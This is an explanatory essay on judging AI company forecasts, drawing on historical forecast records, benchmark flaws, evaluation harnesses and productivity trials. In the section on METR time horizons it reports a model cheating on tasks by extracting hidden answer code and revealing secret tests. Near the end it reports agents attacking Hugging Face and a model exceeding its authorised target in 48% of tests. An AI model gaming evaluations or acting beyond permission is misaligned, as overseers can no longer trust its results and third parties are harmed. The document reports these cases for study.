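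Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment with them, which produced further improvements and kept the trend going. This is also the main argument for expecting trends in AI to continue.

A trend doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extending exponential trends in computing, scores only 7% in *futurist predictions*, a blog post that grades several futurists. In 1999, he predicted that by 2009 people would dictate most of the text they wrote. Chips did keep getting cheaper, but people still typed most of their text. When Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions in 2010, he passed 86% of them. The two counts may not cover the same predictions, but the gap is a good reason to ask who did the grading.

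Open Philanthropy also commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which covered 761 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Each forecast looked at least ten years ahead. The researchers determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For instance, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35%. Technology forecasts did slightly better, at 37%, and economic forecasts did worst, at 19% (17 of 91).

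The rule corresponds to a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, so a prediction also fails if the event happens far too early. Murati's prediction of PhD-level AI had a slip ratio of about 0.2, and Schrittwieser's prediction of eight-hour tasks about 0.5. Both were clear hits in the record of company leaders but would have failed under this rule. The 37% therefore comes from a stricter test than the 45% for company leaders, so comparing them can't show which group forecasts better.

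The rule also allows distant forecasts a larger error. A ten-year forecast gets a window of six years, and a 30-year forecast gets one of 18. That may be why Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than 20. By contrast, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. It covered about 300 technology forecasts. Of the nine forecast attributes it tested, only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect.

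Both studies favour numbers over opinion. In Mullins's data, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16%. That gap is weak evidence for extending trends and ignoring insiders, because all but one of the 61 forecasts that Mullins classed as expert opinion came from a single document, published in 1964 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The data can't show whether experts forecast badly in general or this one report was bad.

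Mullins also concluded that every method beat random guessing, which by the study's calculation would succeed 21% of the time. The evidence doesn't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded less than 21% of the time. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, so the lack of such a result for expert opinion doesn't mean it was better. Open Philanthropy later wrote that it found the guessing baselines in both studies unconvincing.

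Mullins's sample of past forecasts suggests that quantitative methods are better than experts at predicting whether something will happen. The final analysis left out 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years. Among the rest, 52 of the 78 events predicted from quantitative trends had happened, compared with only 19 of the 58 that experts predicted. Fye and colleagues had concluded from a smaller sample that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's results are therefore a reason to doubt that readers can rely on company leaders for what AI will do and on trend lines for the date.

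Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which seems to conflict with Todd's rule that company leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as stated. But Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis. The balance between early and late therefore excludes forecasts of events that hadn't happened, and including them would have made the whole group look too optimistic.

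### Products and self-driving cars

Most of the forecasters in these studies weren't selling anything. Companies that announce a product before it is ready are more like OpenAI, and they do so partly to hold off rivals, as the theory of vaporware predicts. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, cite a 2001 study by Bayus, Jain and Rao of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 47% were more than three months late.

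Wu and colleagues also surveyed senior marketing managers at computer and telecommunications companies about the last product their business had announced in advance. About 70% of the 113 products were late. Those products were late by an average of 9.3 weeks, and the longest delay was a year. If a typical company gave six months' notice, a 9.3-week delay would be a slip ratio of about 1.4.

These figures probably understate the problem. Only 16% of the managers replied, and they were describing their own companies' failures. A canceled product also has no launch date, so its delay can't be measured. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, more than 30% of which were canceled before completion.

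In the survey, delays were also longer when a company had announced a product to answer or forestall a competitor, and when the product was more innovative. They were shorter when managers insisted on punctuality and departments worked well together. There was weaker evidence that companies with a dominant position or powerful partners were more punctual. To the researchers' surprise, products that threatened to take sales from the company's other products were later, perhaps because managers were nervous about replacing something that sold well. AI companies constantly answer each other's announcements with innovative products that replace their own older ones, so on this evidence their dates should slip more than most. But the survey is more than 20 years old, and AI companies now release new models every few months.

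Wu and colleagues cite a study of 101 companies, which found that their market value fell by an average of 5.25% when they announced a product delay. This supports the argument that leaders risk something when they make public forecasts, at least when the forecast has a clear date. The forecast that today's chatbots will soon look "laughably bad" has no clear date, so no company has to announce a delay if it doesn't come true.

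Promises of self-driving cars are a better comparison for many AI forecasts than ordinary product delays are, because the companies were predicting an ability that no machine yet had. A late product usually needs only more work of a familiar kind. Six of the best-known self-driving promises are below.

| Speaker and date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Selected families rode with a safety driver from 2017, and the public without one from October 2020, in Phoenix |
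| Nissan, August 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold none |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
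| Musk, April 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small paid service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Only Brin's promise could count as a hit, and only if a ride with a safety driver is enough. If the car has to drive without one, his slip ratio is about 1.6. General Motors' ratio is at least 2.2. This is a minimum because the service in San Francisco was much smaller than the one the company had promised investors.

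A record of no hits in six doesn't mean that the next promise has no chance. A simple correction, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, estimates the chance of success as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *k* is the number of successes among *n* attempts. It gives 1/8, or about 13%, for no hits and 25% if Brin's promise counts. Even these figures may be too harsh or too confident. The list consists only of famous promises, so it suffers from a selection effect. The six companies also made much the same mistake about the same technical problem, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

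The mistake was largely about reliability. A taxi service has to work almost every time, not just once as in a demonstration. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 100 million miles they drive. Suppose a self-driving car makes a potentially fatal mistake once every 1,000 miles. To match human drivers, its makers would have to reduce the rate of such mistakes by a factor of 100,000. If they halved it every year, a car that already seemed impressive would take about 17 years to match people.

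Most uses of a chatbot don't require anything like the reliability a self-driving car needs. A programmer who checks the code can already use a program that gets it right nine times in ten, but a car that stops safely only that often is useless. The record of self-driving cars is therefore most relevant to forecasts that AI will work unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences, and much less relevant to forecasts that it will help people who can correct it.

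### Early predictions about AI

AI researchers made confident predictions long before there were AI companies. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took 40 years instead of ten, so the slip ratio was 4.

Simon is better known for predicting that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". People often date this to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960 and quotes the passage that followed. In it, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face, so he was not predicting that machines would replace everyone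 by 1980. His claim about what machines would be *able* to do was still wrong, and its slip ratio is now at least 3.3.

The most extreme prediction of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky strongly denied saying it. Another researcher interviewed for the article said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald". A better example of a failed AI prediction is what Minsky himself wrote in 1967, that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, that prediction failed in 1997.

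The famous quotations also make the field look more optimistic than it was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group was right, since no such machine existed by 2022. Muehlhauser thinks the worst hype lasted only from 1956 to about 1973, and that most researchers then became wary of predicting human-level AI. The boom of the early 1980s focused more on selling programs for narrow commercial tasks.

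Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. A researcher who gives such a date may have retired by the time anyone can check it, unlike a company leader whose predicted date is only a year away.

Because of a spreadsheet mistake, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, identified the mistake, and both authors agreed with her. The study is therefore no evidence that expertise in AI doesn't help in predicting it, and no reason to distrust insiders.

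Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows that experts can also misjudge a much nearer date. He said deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. People who quote him usually leave out the ten-year figure, and even that period ended in the autumn of 2026. Software has matched specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding signs of breast cancer in scans, but radiologists read many kinds of scan and look for hundreds of conditions. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

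### One-year forecasts about AI

Predictions from the 1960s are weak evidence of how well an AI forecaster can predict the next 12 months. The best record of such short-term forecasts comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right. With so few predictions, the margin of error on the 48% is about 12 percentage points.

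A prediction is partly successful if, for example, the right thing happened on the wrong scale or a different company did it. Giving partial successes half credit can change the score a lot. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partial successes, so the year's score is 20% without half credit and 45% with it.

The predictions were more accurate on some subjects than others. In an analysis of the editions from 2018 to 2024, which gave half credit for partly correct predictions, those about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, research 63%, hardware 44%, and investment and geopolitics 38% each. The last two subjects had just four predictions each, so their low scores could easily be bad luck. The high score for adoption is a little surprising, because company leaders did worse at predicting how people would use AI than at predicting what it could do.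 One possible explanation is that an outsider can choose any company that seems likely to do something, whereas a leader usually talks about a whole economy.

Many of the failed predictions were too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It took until about 2022, roughly four times as long as predicted. They also expected someone to spend more than $1 billion on training a single model by the autumn of 2024, but that happened later. The authors blame their misses more on timing than on direction.

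Benaich invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the field's success, and he and his colleagues grade their own predictions. They publish a reason for every grade and never edit the original wording, which makes generous grading easier to catch. They also point out that their score shouldn't be compared with a coin toss, because most of their predictions concern unusual events. Someone who predicted each year that no large company would collapse could score nearly 100% without telling readers anything useful.

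### Choosing a class

| Comparison class | Predictions | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and communication forecasts of 1967 (Albright) | Part of a list of 100 | A panel judged that it had happened by 2000 | About 80% |
| The whole list of 1967 (Albright) | 100 | Same | About 45% |
| Long-range technology forecasts (Mullins) | 128 | Within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 37% |
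| Software announced in advance, 1985–1995 (Bayus and colleagues) | 123 | No more than three months late | 53% |
| Computing and telecommunications products (Wu and colleagues) | 113 | On time | About 30% |
| Famous self-driving promises | 6 | Fulfilled by the date | 0% to 17% |
| One-year AI forecasts (State of AI Report) | 69 | Fulfilled within about a year, by the authors' own grading | 48%, or 57% with half credit |

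Studies can find different success rates for forecasts from the same book. Mullins's sample included 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, which contains the list Albright tested, and 12 of them (38%) succeeded. The two studies may not have graded the same forecasts, and Mullins required the event to happen near a particular date, while Albright's panel asked only whether it had happened by the end of the century.

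A claim that AI will keep getting better resembles the computing forecasts of 1967, because a long trend supports both and neither depends on a particular invention arriving on time. The 80% is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging whether AI will improve, but not by how much. "Pervasive business use of computers" had 33 years to come true, while Lightcap gave AI one or two. The 1967 forecast also didn't specify how much use would count as pervasive, whereas "laughably bad" requires a very large improvement. The share of users who still prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers shows how a forecast can be right about the direction of change but overstate the result.

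A claim that AI will have a specific ability by a certain date is riskier. The one-year AI forecasts are the closest match in time and subject, and the strict 48% is a better starting point than the 57%, because nearly delivering an ability by the promised date shouldn't earn half credit. If the ability is useful only when it almost never fails, the self-driving promises are a better match, and the estimate should be much lower. Suleyman's prediction that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025 was of this kind. A launch date for a finished model is better compared with the software products, where delays were common but usually short.

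None of these comparisons fits AI forecasts exactly. Open Philanthropy found that old forecasters rarely said how confident they were and often worded their predictions too vaguely to score. In 1964, for instance, experts predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Records also seldom show how hard a prediction looked at the time, so a high success rate may show only that the forecasters chose easy questions. None of the older industries had several companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make their own predictions come true.

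The most similar past forecasts are the least useful for judging the largest claims. Every forecast of human-level AI whose deadline has passed has failed, but the same is true of forecasts of anything that has never happened, so this base rate of zero is little help in judging Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI". By 1996, every forecast that a computer would have beaten the world chess champion in a match by then had also failed. Deep Blue won such a match in 1997.

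## How far independent measurements can be trusted

A base rate is reliable only if old forecasts were graded correctly, and graders of AI forecasts mostly rely on benchmarks, time horizons and preference rankings. In 2026 researchers found serious faults in several of these measurements. Some faults make models look weaker than they are and others make them look stronger, so readers can't correct for them by lowering every score.

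### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, was for a long time the standard test of programming ability. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. A model doesn't see the tests that its fix has to pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second, stricter review. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct fixes over details missing from the bug report. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

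That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, even a perfect programmer would score about 84%. In that case, the 88% that AI Digest respondents predicted for the end of 2025 may have been impossible to reach through honest work, and the actual 80.9% was close to the maximum. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws were holding scores down, because earlier analyses put the error rate at only 5% to 10%.

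Models did pass some of the flawed problems, though, which points to the opposite fault. The models had evidently seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a particular parameter that the bug report didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned it anyway, along with the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All of them reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. Gemini needed only a problem's ID to recite the fix, including line numbers.

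OpenAI had something to gain from retiring the benchmark, since a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record. But the audit found problems with OpenAI's own models too, and OpenAI published examples that others can try to reproduce.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

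The best score corresponds to about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that an incomplete fix can pass. Models may also have found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Nobody knows how much of the 57-point rise reflects real improvement in the models.

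Mathematicians wrote the problems specially for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them secret. This makes leaks much less likely but doesn't prevent mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

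Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that relies on other people's figures, reports that scores rose after the corrections but the models' order stayed much the same. It says GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier, mostly because of the corrections. That explanation is possible but unlikely. The old score matches 17 correct answers on 48 secret problems. Epoch corrected 12 problems in that tier and removed seven, leaving 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had originally answered all 12 correctly and been marked wrong on every one, the corrections would have raised its score to only 29 out of 41, or 71%. Something else, such as the test settings, probably changed as well.

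If faulty problems hurt all models about equally, a benchmark can still show which model is better. It is much less reliable for judging a claim such as "AI can solve a third of research-level problems" or a company forecast of a particular score.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

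The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long game into a summary. Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

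OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once a game grew long, so the model kept having to work out the same game again (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Enabling two settings to address this raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, although ARC Prize advertises that people can solve 100% of the games. Both figures can be right, because players lose points for unnecessary moves even when they finish a game.

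OpenAI has a good point, since its customers use ChatGPT with these features on. But if every company chose the conditions for its own model, nobody could compare the results. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels. Readers can use the Standard harness score to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter score to see what a model can do with its maker's tools.

Despite the labels, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch story did the same. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 3.0 in log-odds. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% gives a gain of 9.4, three times as large. A forecaster who put those two figures on one trend line would expect far too much from the next model.

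The choice of harness also affects time horizons, but less. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes some of these differences to chance.

### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

In June, METR (2026) published three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests.

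| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring cheating has a problem. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may make it look too weak. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

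The largest is about 24 times the smallest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every 131 days, the choice of scoring rule alone makes a difference equal to 20 months of progress. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers could get different results even if they used the same rule.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That was sensible, but a judgement based on the trend can't be used to test whether the trend has changed.

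Models that don't cheat are also hard to measure, because METR has few tasks that are long enough. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR has timed people completing only five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting errors in the human times might shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would set the trend back by only about two months, while the choice of how to score cheating has a much larger effect.

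METR's public chart also leaves out some important models. A copy from early September listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a time-horizon estimate. METR warns that the chart is not a complete record. The organization has limited staff and publishes only estimates it is confident in. This is good practice, but if the strongest models are also the hardest to measure, the chart will tend to omit them.

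### Who pays and who grants access

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access. For its work on Sol, OpenAI provided a version without guardrails and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, which customers can't see. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it understood that they would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on secret information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

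FrontierMath had a more direct conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems, and could see all of them and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known an AI company was paying. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part.

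OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when other models got around 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and found about 10%. The public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used much more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. It does show how much a company can raise a headline score without doing anything dishonest, and it means that customers could not buy the performance OpenAI had announced.

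A dispute over private testing broke out at Arena the same month. Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick with a rating that put it second on the leaderboard, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rating. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. Arena said Meta had not followed its policy as Arena understood it, and tightened the rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4. They also found that a few large companies received most of the data on users' prompts and votes, which would help them tune their models for the site. Arena disputed several of the figures and denied that the testing was unfair, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as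 it wanted. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells competing models.

Luck alone can't have distorted the ratings much. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a random error of about eight points. The luckiest version will then be rated about 16 points too high, which raises its expected share of votes against an equally good model from 50% to 52%. By comparison, 178 points separate GPT-4 Turbo from Claude Opus 4.6. New votes after the release will also gradually remove the error. Tuning a model to voters' tastes is a bigger concern, because new votes don't remove its effect.

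### From scores to useful work

Even a flawless benchmark would leave out much of what makes work difficult. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and the people it times are new to the project. A model with an eight-hour horizon can therefore do roughly what a newly hired contractor, rather than an experienced employee, could do in a day. METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software tests it. In a small 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its solutions was good enough to merge without further work. They often lacked documentation or proper tests of their own.

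The best-known attempt to measure usefulness directly is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported how long each task took and were paid $150 an hour.

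Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to their knowledge. The projects were also large and old, with unwritten standards that the models tended to miss, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR warned that the result might not apply to beginners, smaller projects or later models. The more lasting finding is that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster, which gives METR good reason to distrust the polls in which Anthropic's staff guessed how much faster Claude let them work.

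METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Its *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI than without it, and that new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

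METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing unaided. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Programmers increasingly let several AI agents work at once while they did something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will be willing to work without it, so trials like this will tend to underestimate the benefit.

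Faster programming doesn't necessarily produce much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks, and making apps easier to write doesn't increase the number of people who want another one.

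The study shows why a company can truthfully report a huge increase in AI-written code while its customers see little change. It doesn't prove that the extra code was useless, because programmers may have put more into each release or written programs for their own use that they never published.

### Figures that companies publish about themselves

Company leaders increasingly support their forecasts with internal measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had defined "leads", chosen the work to be rated and used its own models to rate it. No outsider had checked the index when it came out.

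Simple rating errors can't easily explain the rise. Suppose the true share in August was 15%, and Claude wrongly credited itself with 13% of the work that people had led. The index would then be 26%. But the same error rate would have produced at least 13% in February, when Anthropic reported less than 1%. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, something about the work changed. The definition of "lead" is a bigger problem, because Claude might lead a large share of all work by running many routine experiments while people make the few decisions that matter.

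OpenAI made a similar claim when it launched Astra. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test on its own models and published the result on a page advertising Astra. The result may be accurate, but readers can't tell whether Astra would do equally well on a test that someone else wrote.

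Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research post that he trusts official figures more than remarks in interviews because companies have more ways to catch false statements before they appear in a formal document. Publishing the same measure regularly also makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result later.

### Which evidence is hardest to bend

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how easily a company with something to sell can influence them, starting with the hardest to influence.

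| Evidence | How a company could still influence it |
|---|---|
| A result that anyone can check, such as a proof that a computer has verified | Announce successes and keep quiet about failures |
| Randomised trials by outsiders, and counts of what programmers release and people download | Very little, though hype may affect who takes part or what people try |
| Secret tasks that outsiders run on a released model | Train the model on similar tasks, or pay for the test and see the problems |
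| Public benchmarks that outsiders run | Train on leaked answers, or argue for a more favourable harness |
| Preference rankings | Test many versions privately and tune the model to voters' tastes |
| An outside review of confidential company data | Choose what reviewers see and redact what they publish |
| A precise figure in an official company document | Choose the definition, the sample and the date of publication |
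| Leaders' remarks and employees' impressions | Say whatever suits the company |

The order is debatable in places. METR's review of Anthropic's research ranks below a vote on Arena because Anthropic controlled the evidence. But METR's staff had weeks to judge what they saw, while an Arena voter may spend a few seconds on an answer. A company could mislead METR more easily by withholding information than by lying.

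Evidence that is hard to influence may also be out of date or irrelevant. The 2025 trial was well designed, but it measured tools that programmers have since replaced. A verified proof shows that an AI system can do one very difficult task, but it isn't evidence about whether the system can keep a company's accounts. The review at Anthropic covered unreleased models, so it is more relevant to next year's products than any public score.

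Weak evidence can still cast doubt on a claim if the evidence goes against its source's interests. For example, Anthropic's own figure for AI-written code cast doubt on Amodei's claim of 90%.

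## How to weigh a new company forecast

A reader can weigh a new forecast in six steps that combine trends, past records and the speaker's motives. Following the steps in order makes it harder to count the same evidence twice.

1. Rewrite the claim with a date, a measure and a judge.
2. Decide whether it is about capability, a release date, usage or a social effect.
3. Estimate its chance from measured trends, as if nobody had made a speech.
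4. Adjust that estimate using the record of similar claims.
5. Ask how likely the speaker was to say this if it were false, and adjust again.
6. Write down the result and a date for checking it.

Some statements fail the first step. In December 2025 Lightcap told a conference that people would soon see "a really exciting series of things that we release" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). Nobody can say what would make this false, so a listener can ignore it. Naming a judge also matters, because otherwise the company will judge itself, as OpenAI did with its research intern.

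The second step matters most for claims about work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, is far more alarmed. According to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*, he thinks AI could outperform the best human experts in almost every field within about 15 months, and that nearly everyone will eventually be unemployable. But he also expects a considerable gap between the two, so even if he is right about both, the date when AI outperforms experts is a poor guide to when people will lose their jobs.

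The adjustment in the fourth step should be small if the trend measures the claim directly, as it does for a benchmark score, and large otherwise. This step also works better with forecasts by people who don't run AI companies, such as the one-year predictions with a 48% success rate. Company leaders' own record belongs in the fifth step because it already reflects what they choose to say in public.

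### How much a speech should change the estimate

The fifth step uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 40% is 0.67. The rule is

odds after the speech = odds before × P(speech if true) / P(speech if false)

The table starts from a trend-based chance of 40%. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of statement | Probability of making it if true | Probability of making it if false | Chance after hearing it | Chance if the speaker stays silent |
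|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic speech | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% | 14% |
| Precise, checkable statement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 80% | 23% |
| Speech made either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40% | 40% |

The enthusiastic speech multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the precise statement multiplies them by 6. Leaders risk little by sounding enthusiastic, but giving a number and a date that prove false is embarrassing, so leaders who are wrong are less likely to give them.

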